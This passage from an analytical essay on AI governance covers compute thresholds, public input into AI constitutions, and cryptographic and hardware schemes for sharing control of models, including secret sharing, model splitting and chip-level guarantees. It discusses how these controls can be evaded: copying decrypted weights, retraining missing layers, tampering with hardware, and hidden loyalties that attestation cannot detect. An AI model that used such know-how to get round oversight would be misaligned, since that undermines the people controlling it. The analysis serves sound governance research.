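Yet the same permanence makes published weights a protection against whoever controls the best models. A foreign hospital running a downloaded model in June 2026 would have kept it whatever Anthropic or the White House decided. No developer can offer that security and also keep the power to recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. The sensible course is to publish weights only when the worst likely user could not do intolerable harm with them. Many useful models would pass that test, though the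 most capable ones might not.

Gomes doubts that any one country could enforce such a line. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 despite severe American restrictions on chips, and claimed that it rivalled leading private models. Gomes also compares weights to encryption software, which governments tried and failed to contain in the 1990s because people could copy it so easily. The comparison is a good argument against trying to recall weights but a weaker one for publishing them, because many programmers could write encryption software, whereas very few organisations can train a frontier model.

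### Limits based on large data centres

Many plans for restraining AI rely on frontier training needing enormous data centres, which are easy to find and belong to a few companies. Distributed training weakens these plans. Each participant in Covenant-72B's training needed only eight chips, so a rule that applied to clusters of a hundred or more could have missed a participant.

Limits on total computation are harder to avoid, at least for now. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times as many as Covenant-72B. MacAskill's proposed treaty sets its limit at 10²⁷. Epoch AI calculates that a network as powerful as Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A network with infrastructure worth as much as Bitcoin's could perform about 3 × 10²⁷. The first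 network would exceed the European threshold, and the second would also exceed MacAskill's limit. There may be nobody with the power to order thousands of separate owners to stop.

Epoch AI thinks distributed projects are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade, even though their computation has grown about twentyfold each year since 2020. But a project does not have to match the frontier to be dangerous. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by between 3 and 60 times a year. At those rates, a network with a constant thousandth of the computation that a frontier model required could build an equally capable model after about six years at the lower rate, or less than two at the higher one. This assumes that the improvements work equally well over the internet, which they may not.

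Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of clusters they do not monitor. This would hinder Covenant's method, which requires each participant to have enough memory for the whole model, but would do less against the Pluralis method, which divides the model. Barnett also suggests that governments could monitor smaller clusters, which would intrude more on privacy, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, although the compression that makes distributed training practical also reduces the traffic they could detect.

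Gomes would build the rules into the chips instead. New chips would keep signed records of large training runs, which inspectors could add up across different locations. The chips would also have to report regularly that they were following the rules. Older chips would remain outside this system for years. To prevent unauthorised copies, Gomes would tie frontier models to registered installations. That is hard to reconcile with publishing their weights, so in practice only weaker models could be copied freely.

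The proposal also requires several parties to authorise any remote restriction of the chips, so that no single government or manufacturer could switch off everyone else's AI. The owners would still run their systems separately, but they would need a joint decision to stop one that had become dangerous.

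## The case for control by the public and by those affected

Even when nine heads of government or six companies share control of an AI project, very few people make the decisions. Supporters of public control want everyone else to have a say, particularly the people a system affects most. They accept the argument from legitimacy, but want people to take part in decisions as well as authorise others to make them.

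Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, also objects to leaving decisions to experts. He uses the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term "subpolitics" to describe how data scientists, standards committees and professional campaigners settle many political questions among themselves. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a system certified to official standards complies with the law, so the people who write those standards help decide how fair a system must be. Holding someone responsible afterwards may come too late. For example, after Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, social work there remained more automated and less skilled.

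Plans for public control differ in how much power they give the public. Some let the public only give advice, some let it choose the values a system follows, and others let it stop or replace the system. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, an essay by a New York University researcher, cites a review of 80 projects that invited people to help shape AI. The vast majority only consulted them on narrow details. The essay compares this with the "ladder of citizen participation" that the planner Sherry Arnstein described in 1969. Its eight rungs run from manipulation to citizen control, and she called the middle ones tokenism.

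### Weaker and stronger democratic control

The weaker form of democratic control that Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes covers only the state's own use of AI. It requires that citizens know which systems the government uses, that a law authorise each use, and that a body independent of the executive supervise it. A welfare office could not buy software that predicts fraud the way it buys ordinary office software. Helsinki and Amsterdam already publish registers of their systems, but he found that many entries lacked even basic figures on accuracy or fairness.

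For the supervisor, he borrows an idea from the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, who wanted a separate branch of government to check officials. Taiwan partly adopted this idea in its Control Yuan, which can impeach and censure officials, carry out audits and impose corrective measures. A similar body for AI could stop a system, restrict its use or change how it develops. Since few countries will rewrite their constitutions to create such a branch, he suggests an agency with a board that the legislature appoints.

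The stronger form extends to private companies and lets the public decide whether to use AI at all in a field such as child protection. Bogiatzis-Gibbons insists that these decisions be binding. The public would mainly decide which uses to permit, and sometimes how a particular workplace may use a system, but would not make every technical choice. For example, a country could set general rules for tracking warehouse workers, and the workers' representatives could supervise the tracking in each warehouse.

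He would mostly leave the production of AI alone because anyone with a laptop, coding skills and an internet connection can build many kinds of model. This is true of small models, but frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, so the public could control their production more easily than he suggests. It would have to do so to address dangers that arise during training.

### An experiment with a public constitution

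In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about a thousand Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The two organisations used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a set of written principles called a constitution. A grading model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better, and training then rewards similar answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that the method is attractive because ordinary people can read and debate written principles.

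*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because participants in earlier trials had submitted nonsense. They assumed this would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT never discuss it, so the sample probably overrepresented people interested in AI.

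Participants voted on statements through Polis, an online platform for large discussions. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which moderators kept 275. The moderators removed duplicates, offensive or irrelevant statements, and proposals that the training method could not carry out. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a shorter account from 2023, mentions a deleted proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records, so the public could vote on how the chatbot should behave but not on who could use it.

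To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. For each statement, they multiplied the estimated chance that a member of the first group would agree by the same chance for the second:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A has 700 members, 95% of whom like a statement, and group B has 300, 40% of whom like it. Nearly 79% of all participants agree with the statement, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. To set the cut-off, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took the highest-scoring statements until they had the same number. The last statement included scored about 0.72, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

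*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, misleadingly calls this a kind of majority rule, even though the score lets a large minority block a principle that most people want. The score protects small minorities much less. If 5% of participants strongly object to a statement but otherwise vote like everyone else, the software puts them in one of the large groups, where they barely affect the result.

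The rule also favours principles that hardly anyone could dislike. Those on the final list include choosing the response that "has the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". The researchers had included one example that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, but the groups disagreed about both, so neither made the list. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The public therefore had most influence where it already agreed, while disputes were left to the company and its model.

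### How the public's model differed

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) compares the public's 75 principles with the 58 that Anthropic had written. About half the ideas overlap. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. The last 15 of the company's principles deal mostly with dangers such as an AI that wants power or tries to preserve itself. The public had fewer such principles, though it asked for responses with the least jealousy towards humans.

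Four of Anthropic's principles are about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries. The public's list has no principle specifically about these groups, although one of the researchers' examples was about respecting non-Western perspectives. A constitution written by Americans may be more democratic for Americans and still serve other users less well.

The researchers then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions.

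| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people who used both | 6 | 8 (no significant difference) |
| Social bias, on nine dimensions | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |

The two accounts differ on harmlessness. Anthropic had reported no significant difference between the models. Huang and colleagues give Anthropic's version a score 22 points higher, enough to win about 53% of direct comparisons, and say that this is only just statistically significant. But their table labels the score "harmfulness", so it is unclear which model did better.

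When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model gave evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political questions, however, the public's model declined to give an opinion more often, which made its answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. The participants may have wanted this, since many had asked for an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their views.

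The experiment shows that a company can use principles from the public without making its model noticeably less capable. It is much weaker evidence that the model followed those principles. Huang and colleagues did not measure this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a particular principle. Both models also trained on the same prompts, some of which may have had nothing to do with the public's concerns. Anthropic thinks using the same prompts was probably a mistake.

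Engineers also made choices that the public never saw. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for their harmful behaviour, because training rewarded harmless answers too heavily. The team fixed this by reducing the weight on harmlessness, and found that this weight mattered much more than expected. Two companies could adopt the same public constitution, weight harmlessness differently and end up with very different chatbots.

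In this experiment the public chose most of the values for a test model. Anthropic and its partner decided who took part, which statements to remove and how to train the model. The participants could not stop it. The version of Claude that customers used at the time still relied on a constitution that Anthropic's employees had put together.

### What companies have done since

OpenAI has consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) then reported a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the document. OpenAI made some changes where they disagreed.

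OpenAI's survey included people outside the United States and changed a document that guides models in actual use, while Anthropic's experiment changed only test models. But Anthropic's participants proposed their own principles, whereas OpenAI compared people's views with rules it had already written. OpenAI also decided which disagreements to act on, so the public's input was still advice, even if the company often takes it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* promises more investment in such feedback but does not say that any of it will be binding.

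Consultation can even make it harder for the public to gain power. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions, invites comparison with a supreme court, and its bylaws refer to "people" instead of customers. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that a company can use such language to argue that it already has democratic oversight and needs no more.

### Institutions that could hold public power

Metagov, a nonprofit that studies governance, divides AI into layers that communities could govern separately. Its definition of collective governance, quoted in The Living Library's *Collective Governance for AI*, covers activities as different as voting for board members, organising a union and holding a potluck. A potluck may bring people together, but it doesn't give them authority over a model. It therefore helps to ask which layer each institution affects and what it can decide there. Dividing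 AI into data, training, rules of behaviour and use is enough to compare the main proposals.

| Institution | Where it acts | What people could decide | Could they stop or replace the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Rules and use | Which values and uses to allow | Only if the law makes its decisions binding |
| Cooperative | Whatever its members own | Who manages the system and on what terms | Yes, if they own the whole system |
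| Data trust | Data | Trustees decide who may use it | No, but they can refuse further data |
| Commons | Data, local models and their use | The community sets the rules itself | Yes, locally |
| Publicly funded model | Training, and possibly every other layer | Voters choose the government that runs it | Yes, through the government |

A citizens' assembly usually consists of people chosen by lot, who hear evidence and discuss it before they decide. Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes one national assembly to set the general purposes of AI, and a successor that would meet periodically to reconsider them. Other bodies would make rules for particular fields. A body for elderly care might include old people, carers, care-home staff and owners, and companies that sell AI to care homes. He leaves the voting rules open, which is a serious gap, because owners and suppliers with half the seats could block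 any restriction that needed a majority.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes that companies set up a council of experts and members of the public, which could hold a seat on the board. On a board of seven, the other six directors could outvote it. The paper also suggests giving an outside organisation a "golden share", which would let it block or halt specific violations of the company's mission. This would give the public much more power than a board seat would, if the organisation answered to the public.

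Cooperatives give control to the people or organisations that use a service. Visa began as a cooperative after its founder, Dee Hock, persuaded Bank of America to spin off its credit-card business as a company owned by the banks that used it. The Associated Press started as a cooperative of local newspapers. Both show that competitors can build something large together, though Visa later became investor-owned. But their members were businesses, and neither cardholders nor readers had a vote. A group of hospitals could own a medical AI system in the same way, and patients would gain control only if the hospitals admitted them as members.

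In a data trust, trustees manage data on behalf of the people it comes from. They can refuse a company's request for medical records, but withholding more records will not remove what a model has already learned from earlier ones. In a commons, the community makes the decisions itself. The economist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel Prize for showing that communities can manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. *To be truly participative* applies her ideas to AI through four features: the community owns the resource, makes the rules, shares the benefits and keeps governing for as long as the system operates.

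The essay's author works on a project of this kind in Malawi, a system that lets people report crises by voice. Community councils are supposed to oversee its data, updates and deployment. This is more power than any frontier company has given people through a consultation, but the project is at an early stage and much smaller. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that informal rules have become binding mainly in local groups whose members were fairly equal, had similar interests and could watch one another. These conditions don't hold for frontier AI companies and their users.

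Cost also limits participation. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, point out that training a large general-purpose model can cost more than a billion dollars, and conclude that no community could realistically take part. They concentrate on systems that communities adapt from existing models, where participation can still achieve a lot. One project they cite built machine translation for more than 30 African languages with help from contributors who had no formal training. But a community that adapts a company's model, even one with published weights, has no say over the company's next model.

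Governments could pay for AI models that communities can't afford. The Collective Intelligence Project observes that AI has some features of a public utility, including enormous initial costs and benefits that many people can share. A government that paid for a model could choose its training data, shut it down and decide whether to publish its weights. This would take the most power away from companies, but it would give that power to the state, even though the weaker form of democratic control is meant to restrain the state's use of AI. A public model would need an independent supervisor, and perhaps an assembly to choose its values, to be different from a national project.

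### Turnout, capture and expertise

If few people take part, an organised minority can win. Suppose a cooperative has a million members and 5% of them vote. A bloc of 25,001, about 2.5% of the membership, can then win every majority vote. Choosing an assembly by lot prevents this, because the same bloc could expect only two or three seats out of a hundred, however well it was organised.

A lottery doesn't help if the people it selects don't take part. Bogiatzis-Gibbons considers this a harder objection to answer than public ignorance, because some groups have good reasons to distrust official institutions. He hopes they will take part if they get real power and financial support. In Malawi, for example, travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical budget for developing AI, according to *To be truly participative*. If the money runs out after two years, control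 is likely to return to whoever built the system.

Organised groups can also influence an assembly through the evidence it hears. An AI company that supplied all the expert witnesses could sway the assembly without having any members in it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons therefore wants competing experts, whom members could question as lawyers question witnesses. The organisers need oversight too. In the 2023 experiment, the Collective Intelligence Project did all the moderation. It published its data and explained its choices, but a less scrupulous organiser could have deleted every proposal it found inconvenient.

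The technical work is difficult. Anthropic said the team might not have managed the training without close help from the people who invented the method. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that citizens can decide what a system is for and which risks they will accept, as they already do for other technologies through their representatives, without choosing datasets or measures of accuracy. This argument is persuasive for decisions about whether to use a system, but less so for the choice of values, because citizens who pick a principle have to trust engineers to make the model follow it. An assembly that chose values would therefore need independent testers and the right to suspend a model that failed their tests.

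Public decisions also take time, so an assembly is poorly suited to handling a cyberattack. It could instead decide in advance who may act in an emergency and when that person must hand the power back.

The hardest question is which public should decide. Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants everyone a system affects to have a say, but he doubts that states will give foreigners a vote and expects any international assembly to struggle to bind governments. He therefore relies mainly on national bodies. An Indian assembly, for example, could keep an American model out of India's schools but could not make its developer train it differently.

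## Whether system design can enforce shared control

Several plans for sharing control over AI rely on technical controls as well as votes. MacAskill would encrypt an international project's weights so that nobody could decrypt them unless at least six of nine governments took part. Under Bostrom's plan, data centres would stop unless enough countries kept sending signed messages, and Gomes would build rules into the chips. If such a design works, a party that breaks the agreement cannot run the model by itself, whereas a treaty without technical controls only gives the other parties grounds for complaint.

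Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) ask in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* whether several parties can train and run a model so that each must consent to every computation the model performs. Most designs fall well short of this demanding standard. They control only one moment, such as the start of a training run, and whoever operates the machines can do as they like afterwards.

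### Splitting a key

Secret sharing splits a key into shares so that a set number of them can restore it, while any smaller number reveals nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. In its simplest form, the method uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose that three governments want any two of them to be able to unlock a model, and the key is the number 7. A dealer picks a random slope, in this case 3, and calculates points on the line

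f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means the numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. The first government gets f(1), which is 10. The second gets f(2), which is 13 and becomes 2. The third gets f(3), which is 16 and becomes 5.

If the first two governments cooperate, they know that the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step. A fall of 8 is the same as a rise of 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3, and the key, one step back from the first point, is 10 − 3 = 7. The other two pairs get the same answer. The first government alone knows only that the key and the slope add up to 10. The key could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, or any of the other nine possibilities, all equally likely. A faster computer would not help, because the share contains no information about the key.

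For a larger threshold k, the dealer uses a curve that takes k points to determine. MacAskill's six-of-nine arrangement would need a polynomial of degree five. Real keys are far longer than 7, but a computer can split or restore one in a fraction of a second. The scheme's weaknesses are that the dealer knows the whole key and might keep a copy, and so might whoever puts the shares back together.

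Since 2010, a threshold rule has protected the root key of the internet's naming system. The system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and computers can check that an answer is genuine by following a chain of digital signatures that starts from this single key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps copies of the key inside tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in Virginia and California. About four times a year, it holds a ceremony at one of the sites, which it broadcasts, to sign the keys that the naming system will use over the following months. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community who hold the physical keys to boxes of smart cards, and the device will not work without cards from at least three of the seven. Seven other volunteers hold shares for restoring a backup, and five of them would have to cooperate to do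 so.

The ceremonies are good evidence that threshold control can work for years, but they depend on much more than mathematics. In April 2020, when the pandemic prevented travel, several volunteers sent their keys to ICANN and watched by video while its staff opened the boxes. Nothing went wrong, but the protection that day came mostly from the cameras and the honesty of the staff.

An AI model is harder to protect this way. The root key can stay inside its device, which only has to produce a few signatures every three months, whereas a model uses its weights for every word it generates. Once six governments had unlocked the weights of MacAskill's project, the servers would have to hold them in usable form, and whoever ran those servers might be able to copy them. A government with a copy and enough chips would no longer need the other governments' shares. Secret sharing controls the first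 use of a model very well but hardly controls later uses. To control those, designers have to either avoid assembling the weights in one place or decrypt them only inside hardware that its owner cannot open.

### Splitting the model

Martic and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, wanted a method efficient enough for large neural networks, so they proposed giving each party a different part of the model. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. To train the network, Alice runs some data through her layer and sends Bob the resulting numbers. Bob runs those through his layers, measures the error, works out how to adjust his layers, and sends back the signals Alice needs to adjust hers.

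If two parties each run part of a model on their own computers, neither can use the model alone, and either can stop it at once by switching off its computer. This is an advantage over a split key, whose holders cannot use it to stop a model they have already unlocked.

The danger is that Alice might train a replacement for Bob's part. Martic and colleagues measured how hard this would be. They trained a network, erased one layer, filled it with fresh random numbers and trained again until the network recovered its performance. Their measure is

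hardness = cost of recovering a level of performance ÷ original cost of reaching it

using the fastest retraining method available. A score of 1 would mean that the rest of the model saves a thief nothing compared with training from scratch. A score near 0 would mean that the missing part offers almost no protection.

For two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, full recovery took about 40% of the original training. Recovering most of the performance often took much less, especially for ResNet50. Agents that had learned to play video games by trial and error were harder to restore, because an agent with a missing layer plays badly and has to find useful experience again. Giving one of them, Rainbow, the stored record of its earlier play made recovery much easier.

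The number of missing parameters mattered surprisingly little. Versions of AlexNet that differed about tenfold in their number of parameters were about equally hard to complete. Which layer was missing, and what kind of layer it was, mattered more. Three governments that each held a third of a model's parameters might therefore have very unequal protection.

The 40% is also an upper bound. Martic and colleagues tried four ways of retraining and thought much faster ones probably exist. They also did not test a thief who had recorded the numbers passing between the parts, which Alice would see every day. If the figure held for a model that cost $1 billion to train, a partner with the data and the chips could rebuild the missing part for $400 million. That would deter a small company, but probably not a government that believed its place in the world depended on the model.

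Splitting the model this way also requires everyone's consent. The parties could instead have a 2-of-3 rule by cutting the model into three parts and giving each government two, so that any two governments would together hold the whole model. But each government would then lack only one part, and two could secretly combine their files and permanently exclude the third.

### Parts that stop fitting together

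In a large network of volunteers, a thief can try to see every part of the model by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names, which is simpler than retraining. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, by Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) at Pluralis Research, describes a defence. The company trained Pluralis-8B on other people's machines.

Their method repeatedly changes the parts of a model without changing what the whole model does. Suppose a model's first stage multiplies its input by 6 and its second stage multiplies the result by 5, so the whole model multiplies by 30. Doubling the first number and halving the second gives 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. But somebody who combines the old first stage with the new second stage gets 6 × 2.5, or 15. The real method does this with large random matrices, and the participants discard each matrix after using it.

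After 10,000 such changes, two small language models gave almost exactly the same output as before. Making one change every 30 seconds slowed their answers by 3% and used 10% more memory. Long and colleagues also tried to repair mismatched parts by training them together, which needed at least 60% as much text as training from scratch.

Their formulas suggest a large gain in security. Suppose an attacker runs 1% of the machines, and the network keeps four copies of each of a model's eight stages. Without the changes, the attacker could expect to collect all eight stages after about 25 rounds of reassignment. With a change every 30 seconds, the attacker's chance of getting a matching set is still only about 0.4% after five weeks, or 100,000 changes.

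This assumes that the attacker is small and most participants are honest, which is more likely in a large group than in a small alliance. If nine governments each ran a ninth of the machines and the network kept shuffling them, the formula would guarantee no protection. The governments would be better off each holding a fixed part of the model, though they would still have to consider whether one of them could afford to retrain the parts it lacked. The tests also used models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, far smaller than any that governments would share this way.

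### Computing without seeing the weights

Secure multi-party computation gives much stronger protection. The parties hold shares of every weight, perform the calculations on those shares, and combine only the results. For example, a weight of 7, again modulo 11, can be split into 4 for Alice and 3 for Bob. To multiply the weight by an input of 2 without either of them seeing the 7, Alice calculates 8 and Bob calculates 6. These add up to 14, which is 3 modulo 11, the same result as 7 × 2.

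That example is easy because both parties know the input. To multiply two hidden numbers, the parties must exchange messages, and running a language model involves billions of these multiplications. The model also uses functions that are hard to calculate on shares, so designers often replace them with approximations.

With homomorphic encryption, one computer can instead do all the computation without decrypting the weights. The other parties share the key, so nobody can read an answer without them. When Martic and colleagues wrote in 2018, homomorphic encryption multiplied the computation by more than 1,000, and multi-party computation multiplied it by more than 24.

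The methods have improved since then, but they remain very slow. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, reports that a system called PUMA was the first to run a language model with 7 billion parameters among three parties. It took about five minutes per token, so an answer of 300 tokens, perhaps 200 words, would take about 25 hours.

Smaller models are easier to run. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers ran BERT-large, a language model from 2018, on 128 tokens in about 3 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for the best earlier system of its type. But the servers exchanged 2.4 gigabytes of data and used 37 gigabytes of specially prepared key material for that one run. Over the long-distance connection that *FuseFSS* assumes in its projections, the exchange alone would take about 6 seconds.

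Adding parties slows the calculation further. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five increased the calculation time from less than a second to several seconds, even for small networks and without counting communication time. Nine governments could not run a frontier model this way at a useful speed, and training one would be much harder.

Many of these systems are also designed for "semi-honest" parties, who follow the procedure but try to learn what they can from the numbers they see. Hospitals that want to pool their records may fit that description, but rival governments probably do not. Protecting against parties that cheat in the calculation itself takes more computation.

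Even in a fast version, if the computation hides the user's question from the parties, each can refuse to take part but cannot tell what it is refusing. This problem gets less attention than speed. Splitting the model causes a milder form of it, because a government that holds only middle layers sees long lists of numbers. To use a veto sensibly, the parties would have to agree on how to check each request, and someone would have to design the check.

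### Hardware that proves what it runs

Trusted hardware is much faster because the chip computes on ordinary numbers. It has a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and it can prove which software it has loaded. Governments could combine it with a split key as follows:

1. They agree on the software and the model, and record a digital fingerprint of each.
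2. The chip loads them, calculates the fingerprints itself, and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer put there.
3. Each government checks the signature and sends its share of the decryption key in a form that only that chip can read.
4. The chip restores the key and decrypts the weights inside its protected area.

This approach is the most promising answer to the copying problem, since the people who run the data centre never have the decrypted weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) measured the overhead of hardware attestation, the signed proof, for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Fingerprinting a model took about a minute, and users have to do this only once. Attestation then added between 0.07% and 0.13% to the work.

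Allen and colleagues explain that a trusted computer can certify that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input, but not that the program does what people wanted. If the approved model has a hidden loyalty, the chip's proof that the approved model is running will still be valid, and it won't reveal the loyalty.

Workload size also limits this approach. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant chip for these purposes because the protected area is on the AI chip itself. But in April he wrote, based on a 2025 report, that existing versions did not support work spread over several chips. He added that Nvidia had suggested a later generation would. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so governments could probably share control over its use in this way sooner than over its training.

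Security against the owner is harder to achieve. Companies built these features to keep customers of a cloud service from spying on one another, and the designers usually don't try to defend against sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have repeatedly broken earlier protected areas, including Intel's.

Ansari thinks protection need not be perfect. For companies and criminal groups, he says, it should make cheating cost more than compliance. A state with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protection of a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive, so he would settle for hardware that shows evidence of tampering. This is convincing for limits on training, which a cheat could evade only with many chips, but not for the secrecy of weights. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) includes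 in its list of possible attacks the extraction of a powerful model, for which a single compromised device may be enough. The partners would then find the evidence of tampering only after they had lost the model.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed three ways of sharing control as open problems: trusted hardware, multi-party computation and model splitting. It described the hardware version as hypothetical and called for demonstrations. The individual components have improved since then, but measurements of a chip's overhead don't show that several governments can share a frontier model.

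### Training runs that need several signatures

Governments may care more about whether a training run begins than about each calculation in it, so they could require joint signatures before a run starts. The developer would describe the run, including its size and perhaps its training data and safety tests, and every required party would sign the description. The chips would check the signatures and would not start the run if any were missing. Ansari compares this to the rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon.

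Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest licences that need signatures from every government in a group, or from a majority of them, and that could also expire. They argue that expiry is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block an order to stop. If a run needs a new licence every week, a government whose signature is essential can end it within a week by refusing to sign, and the owner cannot keep it going by blocking messages to the chip.

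The technology for signing a document jointly is old, as the root key ceremonies show. The missing part is a chip that won't run without the signatures, even when its owner wants it to. A company could install a software version now, much like OpenAI's Control Room, which checks whether a research job still has permission, but the company's engineers could remove the check. It would therefore protect the partners against a hasty manager, but not against a company or government that had decided to break the agreement.

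Ansari found no prototype of the hardware version. Nobody has settled who would keep the signing keys, what should happen when a signatory stops answering, or how to add the approvals to the start of a run without delaying it. He rates the idea as speculative, his lowest category.

Similar controls could apply to finished models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists "model locking" among the hardware mechanisms that could support an international pause in AI development, but says that not all of them are ready to use. Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which chips encrypt a model's weights before the weights leave the chip, so that only specific approved chips can decrypt them.

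Locked models could help countries that now depend on foreign companies. A developer could put a locked model on another country's chips and give that country permanent, private use of it. The country could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and the developer could not cut off its access. But as with published weights, the developer could not recall a dangerous model.

### A referee inside the chip

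The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), combines most of these ideas. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on it. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor, which Petrie and colleagues call a guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

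The guarantee processor could report what the chip had done, with a signature others could check. It could also enforce a ruleset, which might limit the size of training runs, require regular tests, or forbid sending a powerful model to unapproved chips. To stop developers from splitting one large run into several small ones, the processors would attach to each intermediate result a record of how much computation had gone into it.

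Whoever writes the ruleset has enormous power over everyone who owns the chips. Aarne and Petrie address this in an appendix on changing the rules. In their basic version, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or groups of states, would all have to sign every update, so any one of them could veto a new rule. Aarne and Petrie expect this to keep out rules that merely serve one country's politics, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the system can be.

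They also consider letting a large majority of states change the rules. A powerful state would probably refuse to join unless it had enough votes to block changes by itself, because the others could otherwise slow down the type of chip it used most. (Aarne and Petrie put this number at n − k votes, but it is one more than that.)

### Updates that expire

An owner who disliked a new rule could choose not to install it. Each update would therefore expire after perhaps three months, and the chip would lock unless a newer one had been installed. This requires a clock the owner cannot tamper with, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock among the things the guarantee processor would need.

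Expiry creates a new danger. If negotiations over the next update fail, every AI chip in the world could stop. An approver that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could even cause this deliberately, by refusing to sign and watching its rivals' data centres shut down. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the existing rules without agreeing on new ones. The number of signatures for an extension is awkward to choose, as a case with three approvers shows:

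| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| One | An approver agrees to stricter rules in public, then secretly extends the old ones for some of its own chips |
| Two | Two approvers refuse to extend and make demands of the third |
| Three | Any approver can hold up everyone else |

Aarne and Petrie suggest several protections against secret extensions. Chips could report their version and block a return to an older one, although a country might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. The approvers could also keep their signing keys inside guarantee processors that numbered every signature, so nobody could approve two conflicting versions. How to build this is an open research question.

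A permanent baseline of allowed uses would make expiry less frightening, because a chip without a current ruleset would fall back on the baseline instead of locking. It could still work in a small cluster, or run models that the authorities had permanently approved. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, since no later majority could take these uses away. Hospitals and banks could keep their AI systems running while governments disagreed about research.

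Making a baseline impossible to withdraw also prevents anyone from reliably fixing it. If researchers discovered in 2035 that a model approved in 2032 could help someone make a weapon, chips could keep running it. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions and might have to come later, which is unfortunate because early versions are likely to have the most failed negotiations.

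Another option is rules that could only become looser over time. Owners would not need to fear future updates, but governments could not tighten the rules in response to a new danger. This makes the option a poor fit for AI, whose risks are still emerging.

### Chips that rivals could both trust

A Chinese ministry has little reason to trust a guarantee processor from an American company. An open design would help, because experts from every country could examine it. But they might miss a subtle, deliberate flaw, and they would still need to know that the factory had followed the design.

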